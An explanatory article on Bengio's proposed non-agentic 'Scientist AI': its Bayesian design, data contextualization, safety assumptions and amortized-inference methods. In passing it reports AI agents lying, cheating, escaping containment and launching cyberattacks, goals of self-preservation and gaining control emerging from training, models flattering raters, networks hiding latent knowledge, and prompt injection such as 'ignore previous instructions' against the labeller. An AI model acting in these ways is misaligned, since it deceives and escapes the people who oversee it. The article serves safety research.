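# What Bayesian Scientist AI systems still lack, and how long the missing parts may take

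## What a Scientist AI is and which parts it needs

Scientist AI is a proposed kind of AI system that estimates how likely statements about the world are to be true, and explains its reasons, without pursuing goals of its own. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a Turing Award winner, proposed the idea with co-authors in February 2025. LawZero, the nonprofit he founded a few months later, is developing it. A user might ask it whether a drug treats a certain lung disease, or whether running a piece of code would open a security hole. It would answer with a probability, and an explanation if the user wants one.

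Instead of Scientist AIs, the leading AI companies are mostly building agents, which are systems that choose actions to bring about outcomes. *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, breaks agency into three ingredients that come in degrees: intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is a preference for some outcomes over others, as when a chess engine picks the moves that lead to a win. LawZero wants a Scientist AI to have a great deal of intelligence, very few affordances and, as far as training can ensure it, no goals.

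### Bayes' rule, and why nobody can apply it exactly

A Scientist AI's probabilities should follow Bayes' rule, the standard recipe for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. Each hypothesis starts with a prior, its probability before the data come in. One multiplies the prior by the likelihood, which is the probability that the hypothesis gave to the data that actually turned up, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. What comes out is the posterior:

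$$P(h \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(D \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

Here $h$ is a hypothesis, $D$ is the data, and the sum runs over every hypothesis under consideration.

Suppose a new compound has a 20% chance of lowering blood pressure, judging by its chemical relatives. A small trial comes out positive 80% of the time if a compound works and 10% of the time if it doesn't. The trial comes out positive. Multiplying each prior by the likelihood of a positive result gives 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for "it works" and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for "it doesn't". Dividing each by their sum, 0.24, gives posteriors of 67% and 33%. A second, independent positive trial would raise the probability that the compound works to 94%.

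The same numbers can be used to forecast the second trial. The probability that it comes out positive is the average of the two hypotheses' predictions, weighted by their posteriors: 0.67 × 0.8 + 0.33 × 0.1, or about 57%. A system that used only the more likely hypothesis would predict 80%. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced Scientist AI, describes this averaging as a safety feature. If two explanations fit the data equally well and only one implies that an action is dangerous, the average still assigns the danger some probability. Ordinary neural network training may put all the weight on the other explanation.

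A Scientist AI has to do this with theories of how the world works instead of two hypotheses about one compound. The theories are written in natural language, mathematics or code, and can be any length. The prior gives shorter theories more weight. Each extra bit in a theory's description halves its prior, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024. A long theory can still end up more probable than a short one, but only if it fits the data much better.

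At this scale, nobody can work through the sum in the denominator, because the number of possible descriptions doubles with each added bit. Even within a single theory there is a second sum, over everything the question leaves unstated. Bengio and his co-authors illustrate this with wet grass. It is easy to say how likely the grass is to be wet if it is raining, but to say how likely rain is if the grass is wet, one has to weigh snow, sleet, a sprinkler left on, and all their combinations. With 300 unstated yes-or-no facts there are about 10^90 combinations, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

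A short theory doesn't make its consequences much easier to compute. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, but we still can't compute perfect play. The equations of quantum physics are also short, but using them to calculate the properties of a large molecule exactly is infeasible.

So the system must approximate the posterior. The plan is to use amortized inference, in which developers train a neural network once, with a lot of computing power, and it then answers many different questions with little computation. The network may approximate the posterior poorly because it had too little training, which more computing power can fix. The posterior itself may also be wrong because there were too few data or the prior was poor, and then a better approximation only brings the network closer to a wrong answer.

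### One question on its way through the system

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest description of the design. The blood-pressure compound can illustrate how the design works.

Before training, the developers contextualize the data by rewriting them so that "someone said X" stays separate from "X is true". A journal article becomes a record that certain authors reported, in a certain journal and year, that a compound lowers blood pressure. That record is true even if the compound does nothing. The developers enter as facts only direct measurements, the output of programs that someone has run, and proven statements. Whether the compound works is then a latent variable, which the data never show directly and the system has to infer.

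The central part is the Predictor, a neural network that takes a statement $y$ and a context $x$ and returns $Q(y \mid x)$, its estimate of the posterior probability that $y$ is true. It can do this in one pass. The Scientist AI proposal compares this to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's System 1, which is quick, intuitive judgement that can be incoherent, especially in unfamiliar situations.

The slower mode adds a second network, the Explainer, which proposes latent statements that might be relevant to the question, such as "the patients in the trial did not know who was getting the compound". The Predictor, not the Explainer, estimates the probability that each statement is true. Suppose the Predictor gives that statement 70%, and puts the chance that the compound works at 80% if the statement is true and 30% if it is false. The averaged answer is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 65%. When there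 are too many latent statements to evaluate every true/false combination, the system averages over a sample of combinations. The user receives the 65% and can inspect the statements behind it.

Whenever a source in the query claims something, the Explainer has to include the claim itself among the latent statements it proposes. Otherwise the network could do well in training by learning only what people tend to say about blood pressure, and it would get little training on questions about the compound itself.

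Fornasiere and colleagues compare the Predictor and the Explainer, which they call the estimator and the generator, to a verifier and a prover. In the theory of proof systems, a weak but trustworthy verifier can make good use of advice from a powerful, untrusted prover. By analogy, the Explainer may sometimes produce misleading or self-serving arguments, provided that the Predictor evaluates them neutrally. This division of labour is attractive because it leaves room for creative reasoning, but it makes the system depend almost entirely on the Predictor. If the Predictor is badly wrong about a subject, it will also be wrong about the Explainer's arguments on that subject.

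The scaffold is ordinary code that surrounds both networks and controls which answers the system releases. People can audit it. It uses the Predictor as a guardrail. The Predictor estimates how much releasing an answer would raise the risk of a specified harm, compared with saying nothing, and the scaffold withholds the answer if the increase is above a set threshold. For example, it would release the blood-pressure estimate but should withhold a recipe for making a pathogen more contagious.

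The scaffold also has to handle forecasts that change what they forecast, as when a published price prediction moves the market. It searches for a number that the Predictor would still return after accounting for that number's release. If several numbers qualify, the scaffold selects one by explicit criteria, for instance by taking the safest, and if none does, it uses the closest fit.

The design also requires consequence invariance, which means that training must never favour a Predictor for the effects of its deployed answers. Even a system that only answers questions affects the world through the people who read the answers, so training that rewarded long-run accuracy would also reward answers that make the world easier to predict. The Predictor can forecast consequences, including those of its own answers, but the developers score it only on how closely it matches the posterior for a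 fixed dataset. The Predictor also keeps no memory between queries.

### Why Bengio wants a system without goals

AI researchers long took human intelligence, including its agency, as their model. In a post introducing LawZero, Bengio included his own research in this and asked whether the approach was still wise. His reasons concern how companies train today's models. His September 2026 post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes two stages. In the first, a model learns to imitate an enormous amount of human writing. People wrote those texts while pursuing goals, so the patterns the model learns reflect those goals. In the second, trial-and-error training rewards the model for, among other things, behaviour that human raters approve of. Nobody spells out what the raters will approve of, and they can be flattered or deceived, so text that tells people what they want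 to hear often scores better than true text.

On this account, either stage may produce goals that no developer specified. Some of them would be dangerous because staying in operation and gaining control over its surroundings would help a system achieve almost any other goal. Bengio expects the resulting behaviour to get worse as models improve, because a more capable system is better at finding actions that serve whatever its training rewarded.

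He wrote the post after a run of incidents in which AI agents had escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks and had launched cyberattacks. The incidents fit his account, but they don't show how much imitation and reward each contributed, and he presents the causes as hypotheses. Bengio and colleagues are less critical of imitation in the 2025 paper, where they say that a language model trained only to model human text is not goal-directed, although later training, or just a prompt that contains a goal, can make it so.

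The same paper gives a second objection to imitation, which applies whether or not imitation creates goals. A model of human text estimates what someone would write. If many people repeat a false claim, a perfectly accurate model of their writing will repeat it as often as they do, which doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the claim is true.

### From the first paper to the end of 2026

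The 2025 paper argued its case without equations. It described a world model that generates theories and an "inference machine" that uses them to answer questions, and it proposed two plans to pursue in parallel. In the short term, researchers would fine-tune (further train) an existing frontier model to serve as a guardrail. In the long term, they would train a new system from scratch on a Bayesian objective. Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to carry out both plans. It started with just over a dozen researchers, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* (2025).

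The safety paper followed in July 2026. It recast the design in terms of the Predictor and the Explainer, gave formal definitions, and proved a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. The bound depends on assumptions, some of which are supported only by informal arguments. LawZero's announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. Much of the engineering is also missing. The paper states what contextualization must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it, and it reports no test of whether current training methods can make the Predictor as capable as an ordinary language model.

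As of early December 2026, LawZero has not released a Scientist AI or published results from a trained one. In late November, its *Research* page presented papers about the design and one small experimental study. The study found that existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters can often detect when researchers have disturbed their internal activations. This bears on whether a model could tell that it is in training, but it does not test the Predictor. Some building blocks do exist at small scale. For example, before LawZero was founded, researchers had trained networks to sample causal models roughly in proportion to their posterior probability, but only in narrow domains and with networks far smaller than those of frontier systems.

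LawZero (2026) announced in July that it will use computing resources donated by Nvidia to train and evaluate core parts of the system at scale. It plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November.

Those products may not be a Scientist AI in the full sense. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reported that LawZero's immediate aim is a tool that attaches to other companies' models, and that its staff call an entirely new model a "maybe". The safety paper rules out starting the Predictor from a pretrained language model, though Bengio and colleagues say that fine-tuning one on contextualized data could yield useful evidence about the approach. A guardrail made that way could work well and still fall outside the safety argument, which assumes that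 the Predictor does not start from a pretrained model.

### Three uses, and what "competitive" means

How far off a Scientist AI is depends on what people want it for, and three uses set quite different bars.

As a guardrail, a Scientist AI checks the actions that another AI system proposes and blocks those that look too risky. It only has to answer questions about harm and doesn't have to discover anything. But it has to remain reliable even if the other system finds its weaknesses. According to the 2025 paper, a guardrail must also be at least as capable as the AI it guards, so the capability it needs rises as agents improve.

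As a tool for scientists, a Scientist AI proposes hypotheses, estimates how likely they are, and suggests experiments, while people decide what to do and carry it out. For this use, its probabilities have to be good on questions that nobody has answered yet. A team that can test only two of ten compounds would benefit from a well-founded ranking of them, even if the system could do nothing else.

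The most demanding use is an agent built on the Predictor. A scaffold could query the Predictor for the action most likely to achieve a goal, carry it out, feed the result into the next query and repeat. The 2025 paper lists this loop as one way a user could turn a Scientist AI into something dangerous. LawZero says that agentic extensions are now part of its research. Besides good probabilities, these extensions would need the ability to plan long tasks and use tools well. They would also need their own safety case, because the existing theorem covers only the Predictor.

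A Scientist AI is competitive for scientific work if it matches the best available agents on the same research task at similar cost. "The same task" means the same starting data and the same end product, such as a drug target that passes a laboratory test. Cost must include people's time as well as computing, so a tool that needs a scientist at every step could match an agent's results and still not be competitive.

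AI agents already do enough scientific work to be a serious comparison for a Scientist AI. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) reports that they generate hypotheses, propose experiments and analyse datasets, and that laboratories have confirmed findings from several of them. They are still inconsistent at completing the full cycle, in which the result of an experiment leads to a revised hypothesis and a new experiment. Zitnik contrasts biomedicine with mathematics, where checking a candidate result takes almost no effort, so an agent can produce many and keep those that pass. In biomedicine each test is slow and expensive, and it answers only part of the question. Trustworthy probabilities matter much more there because a bad guess can waste months, so a Scientist AI probably has a better chance of catching up with agents in the laboratory sciences than in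 mathematics.

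## Turning text into evidence the system can learn from

A Scientist AI would learn from roughly the same text as today's language models. Most of that text records what people have said, and a good deal of what they have said is false. Contextualization, the rewriting step that comes before training, keeps such claims as evidence without treating them as facts. Here is an invented passage from a journal article about the blood-pressure compound, now called C:

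> Earlier studies suggested that C relaxes blood vessels. We gave C to 60 patients for eight weeks. Their mean systolic pressure fell from 152 to 141 mmHg. C is an effective treatment for high blood pressure.

Bengio and colleagues count only direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements as factual observations. They treat everything else as a communication act, a record that a named source said something, with the venue and date.

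By this rule, all four sentences count as communication acts, even the one with the numbers. The article gives those averages but not the readings they were calculated from, so the sentence is only a report of a measurement.

| What the dataset records | What the Explainer must add as a latent variable |
|---|---|
| The authors wrote, in a named journal in May 2026, that earlier studies suggested that C relaxes blood vessels | Whether earlier studies suggested this |
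| They wrote that they gave C to 60 patients for eight weeks | Whether they did |
| They wrote that mean systolic pressure fell from 152 to 141 mmHg | Whether it fell by that much |
| They wrote that C is an effective treatment for high blood pressure | Whether C is effective |

The Explainer can add more than the rule requires. For the first sentence, it could usefully add whether C really relaxes blood vessels. It might also propose that the patients ate less salt during the trial, since the passage mentions no comparison group.

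If the trial's raw data are available, they can supply factual observations, such as "Monitor 12 displayed 141 at 9:05 on 3 March" or "this program, run on this file, returned a mean of 141". Both support the authors' third sentence, but neither settles whether C caused the fall.

The source details help the system tell independent evidence from repetition. Suppose C starts with a 20% chance of working, and a newspaper is twice as likely to report that C works if it does as if it doesn't. Ten such reports from newspapers that investigated separately would raise the probability to 99.6%. If all ten newspapers copied the same press release, their reports count as one, and the probability rises only to 33%.

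Some sentences make no claim. "Hello!" can't be true or false, and Bengio and colleagues treat "Red is the best color" as an expression of preference. The dataset records such sentences only as communication acts, meaning that someone said them. It treats moral statements the same way, so the developers don't have to decide whether moral claims can be true. Only claims get a truth variable, so the labeller must also decide whether a sentence makes one. "C is a promising treatment" would be hard to classify. Bengio and colleagues' argument for accuracy covers only statements that are definitely true or false.

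### Who labels the data, and what counts as a fact

The safety paper does not give a finished algorithm, so developers still have to choose how to meet these requirements. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, sketched one way in an interview with Bengio. Existing language models would label who said what, when and where, and, with some human oversight, draw up a conservative list of verified facts. Bengio replied that this was the plan.

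Existing tools do parts of the job. *ScholarStack* (2026), which organizes research material for scientific agents, comes close to producing communication acts. A language model extracts statements from papers and stores each one with the conditions under which it holds and the sentences that support it. Each entry also shows whether a person or program has checked the statement against those sentences. An entry records what the paper states, which may not be true.

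Other extraction methods would need changes. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) uses GPT-5.1 to rewrite sentences so that each makes sense on its own, for instance by replacing a vague "it" with the name of a drug. Contextualization also needs this step, but it has to keep the judgements of review authors and the references to specific studies, which the paper instructs the model to leave out. *ReFACT* (2025), a benchmark for detecting false details in scientific text, includes a prompt for extracting all facts "that are not opinions or beliefs". "C is an effective treatment" would probably still be extracted because it is phrased as a fact.

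Present models can therefore do much of the rewriting. Deciding which statements should get factual syntax, the form that the design reserves for statements about the world itself, is harder. LawZero's own examples don't settle this. *The Case for Scientist AI* lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement, but the sorting rule in the same post would make it a communication act. The safety paper gives "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a verified fact, yet it treats scientific theories that people communicate as communication acts, so that the system can disagree with the current consensus. Wiblin suggested starting with statements that 99.9% of people would accept. That would supply more factual examples, but it would also prevent the system from revising some of today's consensus.

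Measurements raise a similar problem. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that scientific observations may need their own syntax, because instruments are noisy and experimenters sometimes cheat. The dataset would then contain the statement that someone recorded a blood pressure of 141, and the patient's actual blood pressure would be a latent variable. This looks like the safest choice because it keeps the reading as evidence and still lets the system conclude that the monitor was faulty.

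### What a labelling error costs

Recording a false claim as a factual observation is a much worse labelling mistake than recording a true measurement as a communication act. The false claim gets a posterior probability of 100%, and no later evidence can lower it. With the other mistake, the system loses some certainty but can recover it from other evidence.

Suppose five independent trials of C are all negative. With the earlier example's rates of positive trials (80% if a compound works, 10% if it doesn't), the probability that C works falls from 20% to about 1 in 7,400. But if the dataset records "C works" as a fact, the probability stays at 100%. The system must then attribute the failures to bad luck or bad trials, and it may come to treat the laboratories that were right as unreliable.

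Bengio expects a small percentage of errors to make little difference, and he may be right if the errors are scattered. But a language model that misreads one kind of sentence will tend to misread it throughout the corpus, and such errors don't cancel out. The safety paper calls labelling errors "rare" without measuring them, and recommends data-quality checks and more frequent abstention where safety is at stake. Communication acts can also be mislabelled. If a review article quotes a rival's claim to reject it, a careless labeller may attribute the claim to the reviewers.

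People can't check every record in a corpus this large, but they can check samples. If they checked 30,000 random factual records and found no errors, they could be 95% confident that the error rate was below 1 in 10,000. In a corpus with a billion factual records, that could still leave nearly 100,000 false ones. They would therefore need separate samples for each type of source, and extra samples for subjects where a false fact could do harm.

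Contextualization gives some protection against planted text. If a web page contains "ignore previous instructions", the system records that someone wrote those words. A false claim on the page is likewise recorded only as a claim. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't rule out attacks on the contextualizer itself. It is an obvious target, because getting a false statement labelled as fact would achieve far more than posting it a thousand times.

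Building and auditing the labeller is mostly an engineering job. Developers can measure its error rate against human labels, improve the labeller and measure again. However, a strict labeller leaves few factual records, and almost none about subjects such as psychology or politics. Two assumptions have to make up for this shortage. Bengio and colleagues argue informally for both and describe them as premises that experiments must validate.

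### Assumption 4.10: facts explain what people say

The first assumption is that, with enough data, the most probable causal models will typically explain that data mainly through facts about the world, though they may also include communication acts.

Bengio and colleagues start from the premise that the state of the world usually shapes people's beliefs, which shape what they write. Suppose 20 laboratories all report that compound C works. If each report were a coin flip, this would happen about once in a million times. If C works, and laboratories detect a working compound 80% of the time, it would happen about once in 87 times. The explanation that C works makes the reports about 12,000 times more probable, so it would still be favored even if it took 13 more bits to describe.

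A fact can also explain many kinds of evidence at once. If C lowers blood pressure, that helps explain the trial reports, the monitor readings and what patients tell their doctors. Facts must be consistent with each other too, whereas if two people contradict each other, the records of what they said can both be true. In the interview, Bengio added that scientists, including those who study people, build their theories out of properties of the world, such as intentions and beliefs, rather than sentences of the form "somebody said this". Theories built from such sentences predict less well.

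Social facts can explain statements too. "Laboratories in this field report success 80% of the time, whether or not a compound works" fits the 20 reports exactly as well as "C works". Only other evidence, such as the blood-pressure readings, can distinguish between the two explanations. In politics or history there may be no such evidence, and loyalty, fashion or money may explain what people say better than the truth of their claims does.

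Assumption 4.10 could hold even then, because loyalty and fashion are also facts about the world. In Bengio's flat-Earth example, the best explanation of what flat-Earthers say is that they belong to a group with shared false beliefs. The system can still give the flat Earth a tiny probability, because so much other evidence contradicts it. But if a claim has little other evidence for or against it, its truth variable may explain almost nothing, and then the data hardly constrain its probability. A trained network should be uncertain about such a claim, but the assumption doesn't ensure that it will be.

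Wiblin pointed out that current language models mostly reject conspiracy theories, even though many people repeat them. Bengio agreed, but said that errors most people share are harder, such as the biases that lead to discrimination, which current models reproduce. He expects a Scientist AI to be less prone to these biases because its explanations have to agree with everything else it has learned. That seems plausible where the data contain evidence that conflicts with the widespread belief.

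### Assumption 4.11: factual syntax keeps its meaning

Even a network that has worked out the facts needs a way to report them. Wiblin asked whether developers could train a Scientist AI without any verified facts. Bengio said no, because those facts teach the network how to express a property of the world, as opposed to what somebody said about it. Theorems need not help answer questions about psychology to serve this purpose. The best sources are computer-checked proofs and, above all, programs and their outputs. Users would later ask about people and politics in the same syntax.

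The second assumption is that this will give the Predictor semantic coverage, which means that it doesn't confidently rule out the intended reading of a statement unless the data logically warrant it. Semantic coverage doesn't require perfect understanding, but if a sentence is ambiguous, the ambiguity should show up as uncertainty in the answer.

Bengio and colleagues argue in part that existing language models already handle meaning well, and that contextualized data contain everything those models learn from, plus labels. They also show how to recover an ordinary next-word prediction in principle, by asking for the probability that the true continuation of a text begins with a given word. So the network shouldn't lose its command of language because of the rewriting, although they haven't tested this on a trained system.

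They also argue that many kinds of evidence tie a factual statement to its meaning. The words "C lowers blood pressure" name both the latent variable and the content of what the trial's authors wrote. The variable has to fit with paraphrases, translations, measurements and the statements it implies or contradicts. A hidden second meaning would have to fit all of these too, and would usually increase the number of bits needed to describe the training data. Because the Explainer must add a truth variable for every claim, the network also gets practice with factual syntax in subjects that have no factual observations. Language is compositional, so the network should be able to understand new sentences made of familiar parts.

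But several readings of factual syntax fit the verified examples equally well. For theorems and program outputs, "this is true", "a formal check would confirm this" and "a competent expert would endorse this" nearly always get the same answer. In psychology, the answers diverge. The truth variables let the network train on psychological claims too, but that training rewards predicting what people write, and expert opinion may predict that better than the truth does. A network that learned the expert-opinion reading would fit its training data, but when users asked what is true, it would tell them what experts would endorse.

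Wiblin raised a version of this worry when he said that what the network learned from the hard sciences might transfer well to psychology or fail completely. Bengio replied that it would fail by giving uncertain answers, with probabilities far from 0 and 1. That would be a safe way to fail, but his reply assumes that the network can detect when a case is unfamiliar, and the safety paper describes quick neural-network judgements as potentially brittle in such cases.

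Bengio was less certain after the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, when someone asked which part of the programme might turn out to be hard. He named the risk that the meaning of latent variables drifts during training. He said he had arguments against it but couldn't completely rule it out, and he suggested checking the variables' meanings against those of a normal language model. This check would catch a variable that had come to mean something unrelated, but it might miss a drift from "true" to "what experts say", because a normal language model is trained on what people say.

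### Why hidden knowledge remains a problem

A network's answers may not match what it represents internally. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in 2021 and called it "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK. Suppose a network has learned from patient records that C damages the liver, but no doctor has noticed, so nobody can label that claim correctly. A network that reports what it has learned and one that reports what doctors would say will give the same answer to every question that doctors answer correctly, so training on those questions can't distinguish between them.

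The Scientist AI design addresses the problem by giving the two kinds of answer different forms. Bengio explained in the talk that asking what somebody would say gets the kind of answer an ordinary language model gives, while asking in factual syntax gets the network's own estimate. In the original problem, the variables inside a network are anonymous, so researchers don't know which of them represents liver damage. A Scientist AI instead states its latent variables in ordinary language, so anyone can ask about them. Training also penalizes explanations whose probabilities are inconsistent with each other.

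Bengio and colleagues still call this a partial solution, because a network may hold beliefs that it never expresses as statements. In the talk, Bengio said that in the worst case, the system would answer "unknown" about something it had learned. He argued that its confident answers would remain trustworthy, given enough data and computing power. A cautious user could then treat "unknown" as a reason not to take the action in question.

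This is useful only if factual syntax has kept its meaning. If it has come to mean "doctors would say", the network may assign a very low probability to the claim that C damages the liver, which is worse than giving no answer. The guarantee also holds only in a limit that no real system reaches. The safety paper acknowledges that a network with finite training can be overconfident on some rare questions.

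### What the tests would have to show

Bengio and colleagues propose several tests of the two assumptions but don't specify what results would count as passing. To test the first, researchers would read samples of the Explainer's output and check whether its explanations rely on facts. They would also take the same claims and compare the system's answers to factual questions about them with its answers to questions about what people say.

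A minimal pair is two queries that differ in one respect, such as "C lowers blood pressure" and "most cardiologists would say that C lowers blood pressure". The two will often get similar probabilities, because cardiologists are often right. But if the probabilities stayed similar across many claims, including those where measurements in the dataset contradict the experts, that would be a sign of failure. Researchers could also add 10,000 copies of a false claim from one unreliable website to the training data. This should raise the probability that the website makes the claim but barely change the probability that the claim is true. Fornasiere and colleagues similarly predict that flooding the internet with flat-Earth posts would mainly teach the system about the people who write them.

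Contradiction and entailment tests check whether the system's answers are logically consistent. If it gives 70% to "C lowers blood pressure" and 45% to "C does not lower blood pressure", the probabilities total 115% when they should total 100%. "C works in men and women" must never get a higher probability than "C works in women". A paraphrase or translation should get the same probability as the original. If the English sentence gets 80% and the French one 55%, the answers may reflect what people tend to write in each language.

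These consistency tests are easy to run, but passing them isn't enough. A network that had learned to report expert opinion could do well on all of them, because expert opinion is also fairly consistent across paraphrases and translations.

The transfer test is more informative. The authors propose trying factual syntax on kinds of statement that the network has mostly seen as communication acts. Researchers could check the answers by choosing a field that has measurements, such as the solubility of chemicals, and withholding every factual observation about it from training, so that the network sees only what chemists have written. The network would then estimate solubilities, and the researchers would compare its estimates with the withheld measurements and with its own predictions of what chemists would say.

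If the factual answers did no better than predicted expert opinion on claims that most chemists got wrong, even though other evidence in the dataset supported the correct answer, that would count strongly against Assumption 4.11. Confident answers that were often false would be worse. The network might also answer close to 50% almost every time, which is how Bengio expects it to fail. Those answers would not be overconfident, but they would be of little use to a scientist choosing between experiments.

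To be convincing, the test would have to cover several very different fields, chosen after training so that the developers couldn't prepare for them. Even then, passing would be only indirect evidence of how the system handles claims about people's motives, because nobody has measurements of motives to withhold. Researchers could run early versions of the test on the small models that Bengio told 80,000 Hours he wants to train from scratch, which would have fewer than 10 billion weights. If those models confused truth with expert opinion, a larger corpus of the same kind might not help, because both interpretations would also fit the new data. The developers would then need a new way to teach the difference, and there is no obvious schedule for finding one.

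## Training a network to approximate Bayesian posteriors

A Scientist AI has to turn the evidence in its contextualized dataset into probabilities. LawZero plans to do this by amortized inference, in which one long training run lets the network answer each later question with little computation. Statisticians and physicists already use the method, and for many tables of data it is now the most accurate one available. It works for them because they can simulate what they are asking about. Nobody can simulate the whole world, so a Scientist AI has to be trained differently.

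### How a network learns Bayes' rule from coins

Suppose a coin has an unknown probability of landing heads, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible beforehand. A program picks a value at random, simulates eleven tosses and gives a neural network the first ten results. The network returns a probability that the eleventh toss is heads. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result, so a confident wrong answer gets a large penalty. The program adjusts the network slightly to reduce the penalty, then repeats the process with millions of new coins.

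With this prior, every number of heads from 0 to 10 is equally likely, so about 1 million out of 11 million simulated coins will show seven heads in the first ten tosses. About 667,000 of those will land heads on the eleventh toss. The order of the results carries no information, so the network can't do better than give the same answer for all these coins. Its average loss is 0.838 if it answers 90%, 0.639 if it answers 70%, and 0.637, the minimum, if it answers two-thirds.

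Bayes' rule gives the same number. With a uniform prior, the posterior mean is the number of heads plus one, divided by the number of tosses plus two, which here is 8/12. This is slightly below 70% because some less biased coins also produce seven heads by luck. The developers needed only a program that could produce examples, and did not have to give the network this formula or calculate any posteriors.

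The same holds for any hypothesis $\theta$ and data $D$ that a program can simulate. If $q$ is the network's answer and $p$ the true posterior, the average penalty splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta,D}\big[-\log q(\theta \mid D)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{D}\big[H(p(\cdot \mid D))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid D)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid D)\big)\big]$$

The first part, the entropy $H$, is the uncertainty that would remain even for a perfect reasoner, and training can't change it. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the network's answer is from the posterior. It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise, so the penalty is lowest when the network returns the posterior.

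In *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021), Müller, Hollmann and colleagues proved this for networks that fill in a missing data point, which they called prior-data fitted networks. A network can reach the minimum only if it is flexible enough to represent the posterior. They tested a real network on Gaussian processes, statistical models with an exact formula for the posterior. The network's averages and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones, and they improved as it trained on more simulated datasets. On a harder version with no exact formula, the network came closer to the posterior than two standard methods and was more than 200 times faster than either.

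*Universal priors* (2026) reports a similar result for a different statistical problem, again in cases simple enough that the exact answer can be calculated. On inputs longer than those in training, the network's behaviour matched a modified Bayes' rule that raises the likelihood to a power, which changes how much weight each data point gets.

### What happens when the simulator is wrong

All of this assumes that the real data come from the same process as the simulated data. That assumption would fail if, for example, a faulty recorder wrote down every toss ten times, turning ten tosses with seven heads into 100 results with 70 heads.

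Suppose a coin is tossed ten times, lands heads seven times, and each result is recorded ten times in a file. A network trained on files of 100 independent tosses will treat the 100 entries as strong evidence. It will put the coin's probability of heads at about 70%, which is reasonable, but it will give only a 1 in 36,000 chance that the coin favours tails. Based on the ten real tosses, that chance is 11%.

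More training doesn't help, because it only brings the network closer to 1 in 36,000, the correct posterior for independent tosses. Tests on fresh simulated coins won't reveal the mistake either. The clue is that the results in the file come in blocks of ten. If the simulator used a faulty recorder in one run in a million, the posterior probability of a fault would be close to 1, because such a file is about 10^24 times more probable with a faulty recorder than without one. A trained network might still miss the fault, because so few of its training examples would include it.

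### Tables of data

The best-known prior-data fitted network is TabPFN, which predicts a missing column in a table, such as which patients will respond to a drug, given their age and blood test results. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, trained it on about 100 million synthetic tables. A program makes each table by generating a random causal graph and sending random numbers through it. Every link transforms the numbers, for instance with a small neural network or a decision tree, and adds noise. The program then picks some points in the graph as the table's columns and one as the target, and hides part of the target column for the network to fill in.

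The trained network predicts the missing values in a real table in one pass. On classification tables with up to 10,000 rows, it took 2.8 seconds to beat a combination of the strongest earlier methods tuned for four hours. On a scale where the best method on each dataset scores 1 and the worst scores 0, it averaged 0.939 with default settings, and the strongest rival, CatBoost, averaged 0.752.

Real tables don't come from random causal graphs, so this success means the synthetic tables resemble real ones closely enough. TabPFN's probabilities are Bayesian only with respect to the prior its designers chose, as *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) points out.

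The first version of TabPFN handled tables with up to 1,000 rows and 100 columns. The September 2026 release, described in Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), handles a million rows and 6,000 columns. It has 220 million parameters, which is tiny compared with most language models. It ranks first among 52 methods on a benchmark that scores the whole predicted distribution, not just the single best guess.

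Tabular networks are still weak on grouped data, in which some examples share a source. Fifty patients from one hospital share doctors, equipment and record-keeping habits, so they provide less evidence than fifty patients from different hospitals. *Beyond IID* (2026) compared 11 models on 142 datasets, some of which required predictions for a group absent from the training data, such as a new hospital. Tuned traditional methods beat the open-source tabular networks on grouped data and on very large tables.

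For TabPFN-3.5, Prior Labs added more grouped data to the synthetic tables and changed the network. The new version ranks first overall on the same benchmark. Tuned combinations of conventional neural networks still do better on grouped data, but TabPFN-3.5 matches the best methods on grouped tables with at most 100,000 rows. Developers can therefore repair a simulator once they know what is wrong with it. Prior Labs found the problem by comparing predictions with real outcomes, which is hard to do for questions that nobody can answer yet.

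### Colliding neutron stars

Physicists use the same penalty to infer causes from measurements, and call this simulation-based inference. Because their simulators are based on established theory, physicists have less reason than TabPFN's designers to worry about the prior.

*Real-time inference for binary neutron star mergers using machine learning* (Dax, Green and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to gravitational waves from pairs of neutron stars that spiral into each other. Astronomers want to know where to point their telescopes before the light from the collision fades. The network estimates 17 unknowns, including the stars' masses and spins, their distance and their position in the sky. The team simulated 30 million signals, added detector noise and trained the network for about a week on a single graphics processor.

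The network now analyses a new signal in one second, while other accelerated methods took between about 20 minutes and two hours for a full analysis. Its estimate of the region of sky that probably contains the source was typically 30% smaller than the one from BAYESTAR, a fast approximate method astronomers use for alerts. On two real mergers, the network's results agreed with the published analyses.

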